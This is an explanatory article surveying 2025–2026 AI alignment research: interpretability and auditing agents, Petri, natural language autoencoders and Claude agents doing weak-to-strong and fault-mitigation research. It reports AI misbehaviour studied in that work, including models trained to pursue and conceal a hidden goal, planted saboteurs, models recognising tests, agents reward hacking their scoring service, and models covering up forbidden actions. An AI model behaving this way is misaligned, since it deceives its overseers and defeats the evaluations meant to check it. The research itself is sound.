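In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent to study circuits, which are groups of components inside a model that together perform a task. One famous circuit helps GPT-2 complete the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time. It looked at some results, wrote three to five hypotheses about what the component did, and chose new experiments to test them. For example, it could replace the component's output on one sentence with the component's output on another and see whether the model's answer changed. On average, it used its tools about 14 times per component.

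The researchers compared the agent's explanations of six circuits with published human explanations, using GPT-5 to judge whether they matched. The agent did fairly well, but so did a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results and answered in one go. The researchers compared only final answers, so the agent got no credit for designing better experiments.

Claude also knew at least one of the answers beforehand. When the researchers asked it about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the components, their exact positions in the network and what each one did. This would have been easy to miss, because while studying the circuit Claude never mentioned recognising it, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still made mistakes. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

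To find out how much Claude relied on the experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones. Claude's scores barely fell until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, and then they dropped sharply. If Claude had relied only on memory, its scores should have stayed the same, so it must have used the experiments to some extent. When more than half of the data was noise, Claude may have still done well because it found the real pattern, or because it filled in the gaps from memory.

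Published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one. The agent did not consistently find this in its experiments. When the team checked 150 other texts, the component attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published label.

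Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no published answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights (the numbers set during training) should barely change what the model does. On the five tasks they tried, the agent's groups of components scored better than random groups on average, but worse than the experts' groups. This check can show that components belong together, but not that the agent has described their job correctly.

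### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can plant a flaw in a model and count how often an auditor finds it. Because they already know the right answer, they don't have to rely on published explanations. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three AI agents that the company had tested this way. Anthropic had already given one of the tests to teams of human researchers. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can restart an agent from scratch as often as they like.

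The model in that test had a hidden goal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later reused the model, describes how it acquired the goal. The model first learned from fictional research documents about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide the reason. An auditor might easily notice the model's preference for chocolate in recipes, but to win, the auditor had to discover that the model was trying to please reward models.

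The first agent, called the investigator, could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of single runs. It often got stuck on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Repetition helps because only one run has to find the answer. If ten runs each had an independent 13 percent chance, at least one would succeed about 75 percent of the time, but the right answer would still have to be picked out from the wrong ones.

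Another agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88 percent of runs, its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

A commenter on Anthropic's post pointed out that the agents had missed a model that deliberately did poor research and one that wrote code to pass specific tests without solving the problem. Both flaws would be especially harmful in an AI that did alignment research. But too few behaviours were planted to conclude from these misses that dangerous flaws are generally harder to find.

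The investigator's success rates may be too optimistic, because Anthropic used the same hidden-goal model to develop the agent and to test it. Planted flaws may also differ from those that arise by accident. However, Anthropic also used the agents in its audit of Claude 4, where they found notable behaviours that nobody had planted.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a new investigator agent on a much larger set of 56 models. The team planted 14 behaviours, using four training methods for each, and trained the models not to confess. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent found the planted behaviour about 37 percent of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50 percent. In both cases, the agent could submit up to ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. In a real audit, somebody would have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

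The best tools used another AI to write a wide range of prompts and collected the model's responses, without looking inside the model. For example, one model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, which the agent was unlikely to see in ordinary conversation. One tool asked the model to write messages its users might send, and several of these came from supposed Anthropic researchers. When the agent sent those messages back, the model gave glowing feedback.

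Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped a lot, mostly with flaws that were easier to find. But a tool could reveal clear evidence of a flaw without helping the agent find it. Some agents used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Others followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour and didn't realise it was important. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing a tool together with the agent that will use it.

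*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no false alarm about two harmless models. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence about whether auditing would catch scheming models.

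### From a scenario to a Petri score

Auditors also need to compare models that have no planted flaw. Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as an AI accountant that discovers its own mistake. According to Anthropic, an auditing agent then creates a simulated setting with suitable tools and background information. For the accountant, it might invent a company's books, simulate an email system and play the accountant's manager. It adapts the scenario as the model responds. Another AI reads the transcripts, scores them for problems such as deception, and picks out the ones people should read. The researcher can use these to improve the scenarios and run the audit again.

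The scores depend heavily on the scenarios. Sheshadri and colleagues included Petri among their investigator's tools, but most of Petri's standard scenarios at the time concerned opportunities for sabotage. These had little to do with many of the planted behaviours, so a model that flattered its users could have done well in them. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic has added measures to make Petri's tests harder to recognise, and calculates a "realism win rate" that reflects how hard it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real conversations. The AI that scores the transcripts can also make mistakes, such as missing a subtle lie or treating a harmless joke as deception.

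A model's Petri score could therefore improve because the model became more honest, got better at recognising tests, or had remaining faults that the scenarios didn't reveal. This ambiguity matters more now that researchers use such tools to judge new training methods, as Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes.

### Translating activations into text

If a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so, a person reading the transcript may not notice. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which might reveal this by translating a model's activations into ordinary sentences.

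An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the list of activations from one point in a text and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens (words or parts of words). The other, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to recover the original list. Training rewards the pair for making the recovered list as close as possible to the original. The researchers measure their success as

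score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average list scores 0. The Claude NLAs in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can get a high reconstruction score without being true, or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbaliser began to write garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers largely solved this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the finished NLA's descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

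The researchers also tested whether changing the description would change the model's behaviour. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that began with a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of the first line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had planned its rhyme in advance. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, and carrots with cheese. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, Claude then ended the poem with a mouse or a house. This is good evidence that the description had captured something Claude was using, though the edit often failed or produced odd lines.

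NLAs have also helped researchers fix a real fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which confirmed their explanation. Counting Russian replies would not have shown them why the fault occurred.

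### Signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The rate was 16 percent in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, although Claude never mentioned the possibility of a test in its answers. In ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website, the rate was below 1 percent.

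Nobody can check these figures directly, because there is no independent record of what Claude internally represents as a test. The researchers instead checked them indirectly, by making changes that should raise or lower Claude's awareness of being tested. When they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the NLA detected fewer signs of awareness or about the same number. When they altered Claude's activations to make it more or less aware of testing, the NLA's measurements rose or fell as expected.

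These checks suggest that NLAs can show which of two tests looks more artificial to a model, but they don't show that Claude recognised exactly 26 percent of the coding problems as tests. The researchers sampled 50 random points in each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. The percentage would probably change with a different number of points. In one scenario, where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than Claude's written reasoning did.

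NLAs also helped an auditing agent with the model that secretly tried to please reward models. According to Anthropic, an agent with an NLA discovered the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85 percent of the time. (The test used a different auditor from the 2025 experiment, so these rates aren't comparable with the earlier 13 percent.)

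### Fluent but false descriptions

In the carrot poem, one NLA description referred to someone "wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly the same during training even as reconstruction improved.

The way NLAs learn may help explain this, because a description can score well while getting important details wrong. For example, an NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. This was wrong, but it could still help the reconstructor recover activations related to Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims from descriptions, removing true ones usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related topic did more harm than removing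 completely irrelevant ones.

The researchers found that claims about a passage's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. They checked these claims against the original text, which they can't do for a claim that Claude is planning to deceive someone. The same patterns may hold for such claims, but nobody has shown that they do.

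Another kind of tool, called an activation oracle, answers a researcher's questions about a model's activations, but the question can suggest an answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple wording changes shifted oracles' scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. When the researchers asked one oracle why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave a confident but made-up and unrelated story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its output mentions deception, this is somewhat stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about deception.

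Simpler tools are less likely to produce made-up details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which uses a single fixed calculation for each layer to list words related to what the model is processing. A list of words can't explain how the ideas are related, but it can help check a more detailed description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly used other interpretability methods to test several of the NLA's suggestions.

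### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey (3 December 2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts produce behaviour. This has proved difficult, and the team now gives more attention to research that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by December 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

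One reason for the change is that people can now learn less from what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led to those actions, but a model's own account may be incomplete or false.

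Lindsey argues that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, it becomes more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. NLAs are one way to do this, but in May they were too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. They also describe only what a model represents at one moment, not how that leads to its behaviour.

NLA descriptions can be false, so Anthropic tries to confirm them by other methods before fully trusting them. Even an unreliable description could be useful in a monitor, because an alarm would direct people to a particular conversation that they could examine in other ways. But these tools may be unable to put some of the information in a model into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods might detect even if a verbaliser couldn't describe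 it.

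## Claude agents that studied weak-to-strong supervision

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, describes Claude agents whose job was to invent better ways of training a model. This is more open-ended than the work of auditing agents, which look for flaws in models that people have already trained. The agents studied weak-to-strong supervision, in which a less capable model provides the feedback for training a more capable one. Alignment researchers expect that people will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and this setup stands in for that problem.

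### A weak teacher and a strong student

That problem is hard to study directly, because researchers who can't tell which of a system's answers are good also can't measure whether their training has worked. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small model in place of the human supervisors. The work came from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which hoped to use such methods to align the first model able to automate alignment research. Two of the team's members, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later worked on the Claude experiment.

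Suppose the task is to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The researchers train a small model, the weak teacher, on examples with correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples, getting many of them wrong, and a larger model, the strong student, learns from the teacher's labels alone. The researchers also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well the student could have done, and they call that copy's score the ceiling.

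A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would repeat all the teacher's mistakes. But a large model usually knows a lot about a task before anyone trains it on that task. The teacher's labels may be good enough to show the student what the task is, and the student can then use its own knowledge to do it better than the teacher.

Burns and colleagues found that this often works. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling when the teacher was about as capable as GPT-2. It closed nearly 80 percent when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher. On the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which replies people prefer, ordinary training usually closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

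They also tested aligning models in a chain, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. This helped on chess puzzles but made little difference on language tasks and none on the ChatGPT data. This early test therefore gave only mixed support to the plan for each generation of AI to align the next.

Using small models in place of people may also make the problem look easier than it is. Today's large models are not especially good at imitating the mistakes of smaller ones, but a model trained on huge amounts of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case of imitation by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it. The average share of the gap that the student closed fell from about 20 percent to almost zero, and from about 80 percent to 5 percent with the reward for confidence.

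### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues call this share the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher gets 60 percent of the answers right, the student gets 75 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the PGR is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. The score is negative if the student does worse than its teacher.

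PGR becomes unreliable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. With a teacher at 79.5 percent and a ceiling of 80, a student at 81 percent would have a PGR of 3. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) report one value above 15 in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing two models far apart in ability.

Nobody can calculate PGR without correct labels. People supervising a system that knew better than they did would not have those labels, so they could not measure the ceiling. They would have to develop a training method on tasks with known answers, then rely on it for tasks without known answers.

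### Nine agents and a scoring service

Wen and colleagues used two freely available Qwen models. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times as large. Both are small enough that a training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three datasets, covering chat, maths and code. In the chat dataset, the model had to choose the better of two replies. In the other two, it had to classify a maths solution or a piece of code as correct or incorrect. Each dataset came with two held-out tests, one similar to the training data and one different. For maths, the second test used recent problems from a well-known competition, and for code it used harder programming problems.

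To get a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data:

- training the student on all of the teacher's labels
- training it only on labels the teacher was confident about
- drawing out the student's own judgement without using labels
- training the student to write criticisms that help the teacher judge.

Their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

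The team then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each had its own workspace, but the agents could post findings to a shared forum and exchange code. They also had the code for the human baselines. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, so an agent had to send its model's predictions to a separate scoring service, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

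The agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours. In the example with a teacher at 60 percent and a ceiling of 80, the student would score 64.6 percent with the human result and 79.4 percent with the agents' result. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

This is a large improvement for the money, but the comparison between people and Claude was uneven. The two researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could start from the researchers' code and were free to invent new methods. The agents also worked about seven times as many hours, assuming both researchers worked eight hours a day for all seven days, or 112 hours in total. The result shows that the agents could make rapid progress on this problem, but not how they compare with a human team with the same freedom and hours.

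### How one method repairs doubtful labels

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. Before the student learns from the teacher's labels, the method corrects them by combining an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong with the strong model's predictions.

Before any training, the program prompts the strong model to choose the better of two replies. It repeats the question in several wordings and with the replies in both orders. If the model's answer changes with the wording, its answers on that example should count for less.

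The program next estimates how the teacher's error rate varies across different kinds of examples. For instance, the teacher might be reliable when it is confident and the strong model agrees, but close to guessing when neither is true. The program has no correct labels to compare with, so it looks for the pattern of errors that would best explain the labels the teacher gave.

It then combines the two sources using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the teacher says that reply A is better, but the strong model gives A only a 30 percent chance. Suppose also that on examples like this one, the teacher picks A 70 percent of the time when A really is better, and 40 percent of the time when B is. The probability that A is better is then

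(0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.43.

The calculation turns the teacher's firm "A" into a slight preference for B. With a more reliable teacher, who picks A 90 percent of the time when A is better and 10 percent of the time when it isn't, the same calculation gives a 0.79 probability that A is better, so the label still favors A, though less firmly.

The student then trains on these revised probabilities. After training, its predictions are usually more accurate than the original strong model's, so the program uses them to estimate the teacher's errors again, revises the labels and repeats the training. The program goes through this cycle twice.

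The method works best when the teacher and the strong model make different mistakes. If both prefer longer replies regardless of quality, they will agree on the wrong answer whenever the longer reply is worse, and the program will treat their agreement as a sign that the label is right. This could be a serious problem when people are the teachers, because models learn many of their opinions from human writing.

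### What helped the agents

People gave each agent a different starting direction. In *Import AI 454*, Clark (2026) quotes the researchers calling these directions short and very ambiguous. One direction was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with methods that use no labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), another agent began with interpretability tools, and another with giving some training examples more weight than others.

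A second team of nine agents started without directions. They soon settled on a few similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and made slower progress. Their best PGR was still almost three times the human baseline. There was only one team of each kind, and the agents within a team shared their findings, so some of the difference could be luck. In a later Anthropic study of a different problem, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no link between the variety of ideas and performance (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

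Agents did worse when Wen and colleagues gave them more detailed guidance. In early trials, the agents had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing an idea, planning, writing code, running a small test and then running the full experiment. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent that was free to choose its next step would often test the assumption first with an experiment that used little compute, whereas an agent following the fixed sequence had to move on to full training.

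The researchers also tried having Claude write a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of these sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them couldn't change course as easily when early results were bad. These lessons come from development runs, not full experiments, so they are only suggestive.

The agents' methods grew more complex at first, then stayed about as complex while PGR kept improving. Complexity levelled off partly because the agents often removed parts of a method to see whether they mattered, and dropped the ones that didn't.

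### Results on other tasks and on Claude

To see whether the methods worked beyond the chat data, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to the maths and code datasets. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove parts. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half as high. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code than for maths.

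The team also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from random variation. Sonnet 4's initial preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they made the model choose A or B immediately, and that letting it reason first might have worked better.

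The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results "vanished in production". That slightly overstates the result, because the method that failed on Sonnet 4 was not the one that had reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary may have caused the confusion by saying the trial tested the agents' most effective method, whereas the technical account identifies the method as EM Posterior. Nobody has reported how the 0.97 method performs on a model of that size. The trial is still a warning that gains on small models may not carry over to larger ones, since EM Posterior had more than tripled the human result on the small models.

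Human-designed methods have similar trouble. Le and colleagues trained students on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others meant to measure the same quality, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Students that beat their teachers on familiar data often lost much of that advantage on a new collection, and some did worse than their teachers. Le and colleagues got better results with a method that keeps the student's internal activity close to what it was before training, though it didn't help in every case.

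### When a test set becomes a tuning set

The agents could ask for a score after every change, which made their held-out test much less informative. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions, and an agent trains 100 models that would each get 75 percent right in the long run. Luck would typically move each score up or down by about 1.4 points. If each model's luck were independent, the best of the 100 would score about 78.4 percent on average. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, that model's PGR would appear to be 0.92 instead of its true value of 0.75.

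In practice, models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes, so picking the best one would usually exaggerate its score by less. This kind of luck is very unlikely to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, especially since the best method also did well on maths. But it could easily explain some of the differences between the agents' leading methods.

Scores can also guide the training itself. When Burns and colleagues stopped training at the point where the student did best on the correct labels, PGR on language tasks was about 0.10 higher than when they chose the point using the teacher's labels. They called using the correct labels this way "cheating", because people supervising a more capable system wouldn't have them. They too scored their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until the end.

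Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become a tuning set, which developers use to choose between methods. Limiting the number of submissions would not have helped much, because the agents just planned their submissions more carefully unless the limit was extremely strict (around ten in hundreds of hours of work).

The agents also engaged in reward hacking, exploiting patterns in the data and weaknesses in the scoring set-up. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when the team fixed some of them, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the hacked entries, so they don't account for the reported results, although undetected hacks are harder to rule out.

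Testing on different data did not always expose the problem. In maths and code, some methods that relied on patterns in the dataset also scored well on the supposedly different tests, because those tests contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents develop methods on several kinds of task, then testing the methods on entirely new datasets.

### Whether evaluation is now the bottleneck

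Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without gaming them. Their experience supports the view that such evaluations are difficult to design. They put a lot of effort into making all three datasets hard to exploit, but only the chat data held up well enough for the main search. The agents found too many ways to do well on maths and code without using either the teacher's labels or the student's knowledge.

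There is less evidence that the bottleneck has already moved. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which Burns and colleagues had already invented. Anthropic says the result is "certainly not" a sign that models have become general-purpose alignment scientists. The experiment shows how quickly agents can work once people have defined success, which many alignment researchers are still trying to do.

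Bowkis and colleagues place the experiment at an early stage of automation, where people set the targets and judge whether agents are gaming them. At a later stage, agents would themselves come up with ideas like weak-to-strong supervision and measures like PGR.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks when AI systems will be able to propose their own research directions, which he describes as "the only meaningful role a human played in this research". But people also chose the problem, built the datasets, wrote the baselines and caught the hacks. The agents that were given no directions did fairly well, so the directions may have been one of the easier human contributions to replace.

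Anthropic also suggests that agents may not need much research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, if they can try enough ideas cheaply. Several directions the researchers had expected to fail worked, which gives this some support. But trying many ideas only helps when a quick, reliable score can identify which ones succeeded.

Better weak-to-strong methods might eventually help with research that has no such score. Anthropic hopes to use them to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as deciding how to scope a research project. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, argues that telling whether such training worked requires a source of correct answers more reliable than ordinary human supervision. For project scoping, a laboratory could complete a sample of the proposed projects and see how they turned out. This would be slow and expensive,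 but it wouldn't depend on how convincing the proposals sounded.

### Readable methods and "alien science"

For now, people can follow what the agents did. Wen and colleagues found most of the methods simple and intuitive, and said understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. The agents' logs also record failed experiments, which researchers usually leave out of their papers.

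One of the agents' methods, Overlap Density, reached a PGR of 0.75. It keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model organises information internally. Wen and colleagues give it as an example of the few ideas they describe as "alien", but it isn't alien, because Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) had already used the name and much of the idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They defined overlap density as the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one that only the student can learn. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student learns the hard pattern from them. The agents' method chooses examples in a different way.

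Other parts of the agents' work have human precedents. EleutherAI had tried dropping or relabelling examples when a simple classifier that read the strong model's internal activity disagreed with the teacher. It used the same small Qwen teacher as the agents but a different student, and the results were generally poor. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from a technique that Burns and others had published for finding a signal of truth inside a model without labels. It then trains the student to give the same answer when the two replies swap places. The agents seem to have done well largely by combining and adjusting known ideas until they worked on this problem, and a lot of human research on machine learning proceeds the same way.

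Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that to trust a method with superhuman models, researchers would need to understand when and why it succeeds, as well as see strong benchmark results. By that standard, people only partly understood the agents' methods, even though they could read them. They could explain the failures on code and on Sonnet 4 afterwards, both times concluding that the strong model's own judgement gave too weak a signal. With a fuller understanding, they could have predicted those failures, perhaps by first checking the strong model's unaided answers on a small sample with correct labels.

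Wen and colleagues expect even this partial understanding to become harder to achieve if developers reward agents only for results. Agents might then find methods that score well but people can't follow, or that contain errors people can't spot. Anthropic calls this "alien science". As one remedy, Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can check, which a later section discusses. The experiment gives little evidence about how soon the problem will arise, because its methods used familiar tools and ran on very small models.

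## Claude agents that trained models out of ten faults

Four months after the weak-to-strong experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave automated alignment researchers a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to train ten known faults out of small, freely available models. The faults included sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user believes something else, and deception, where a model lies under pressure.

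Public benchmarks already measure all ten faults, so nobody had to judge the agents' ideas by reading them. Chen and colleagues chose the problem partly because they could test whether a fix worked. Bowkis and colleagues had warned that errors in AI research can go unnoticed on tasks that are hard to supervise.

### From literature survey to trained model

Each run began with four agents based on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods in enough detail to reproduce them. Five Opus agents then worked on the same fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

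In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper. A separate copy of Opus read the code and rejected it if it used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Another check made sure the code matched the paper. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared the result with the others.

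The ban on copying matters because Claude behaves much better than these small models. Without it, an agent could have written thousands of good answers and trained a small model to imitate them, but that wouldn't help align a model more capable than Claude. About three quarters of the methods instead trained the small model on its own answers.

Agents could not change their short papers after seeing the results. This stopped them from inventing an explanation to fit a lucky score, and it left people with a readable record of all 1,601 methods.

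### How one zero wipes out a score

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. On each benchmark, the study measures how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covered:

gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (1 − untrained score)

A model whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 has closed 0.6 of the gap. This measure resembles the PGR in the April study, except that the ceiling here is a perfect score.

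The overall score is the geometric mean of the gaps closed on each benchmark, so an agent can't make up for ignoring one benchmark by doing very well on the others. If an agent closes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 of the gaps on three benchmarks, its score is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.38, which is close to the ordinary average of 0.4. If it closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0 of the gaps, the average is still 0.4, but the score is 0.

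Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when agents optimise for a single benchmark. In one run on prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on its own benchmark. It closed only 2 percent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their gains on the other teams' benchmarks averaged close to zero.

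### Results on the ten faults

With several benchmarks to improve at once, the agents made progress on every fault, though much more on some than on others.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
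| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
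| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's stated belief | 26% |

The agents were optimising for these benchmarks, and each score is the best of many attempts (usually 150 to 220), so luck inflates the scores somewhat. The other tests are more informative.

In April, the held-out test had become a tuning set. This time the agents never received a score on the hidden benchmark, and the operating system blocked them from reading it. For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

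Some of the hidden benchmarks were quite similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden test used new games from a collection the agents were already working on. The hidden tests also covered the same narrow version of each fault as the visible ones. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate problems, so a model that passed the deception tests might still lie when told to.

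Petri's simulated conversations were a broader test, because an auditing agent invented new scenarios for each fault. A judge, also a Claude model, rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The agents' methods improved the ratings for almost every fault and conversation length. In a closer look at two faults, the average rating for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, but the rating for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. Although the two scales aren't equivalent, the deception method looks much less impressive in the audit, where it moved the rating 28 percent of the way to a perfect score, than on its benchmarks, where it closed 82 percent of the gap.

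The methods also worked for training models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The largest had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is still small. But the result is better than in April, when a method developed on small models gave no clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

### What the capability check missed

A model can become safer by becoming less useful, so the study rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school mathematics or the ability to follow instructions. General knowledge was largely preserved, but the ability to follow instructions fell for all ten reported methods, including by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

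The check let these losses through because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a score had to fall by more than about 11 to 13 points before chance could be ruled out. Any one of the smaller falls could be bad luck, but ten falls out of ten almost certainly mean that the training did some harm. Anthropic's claim in its summary that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong. In the current version of the paper, Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserved capability, a word missing from the first version's abstract.

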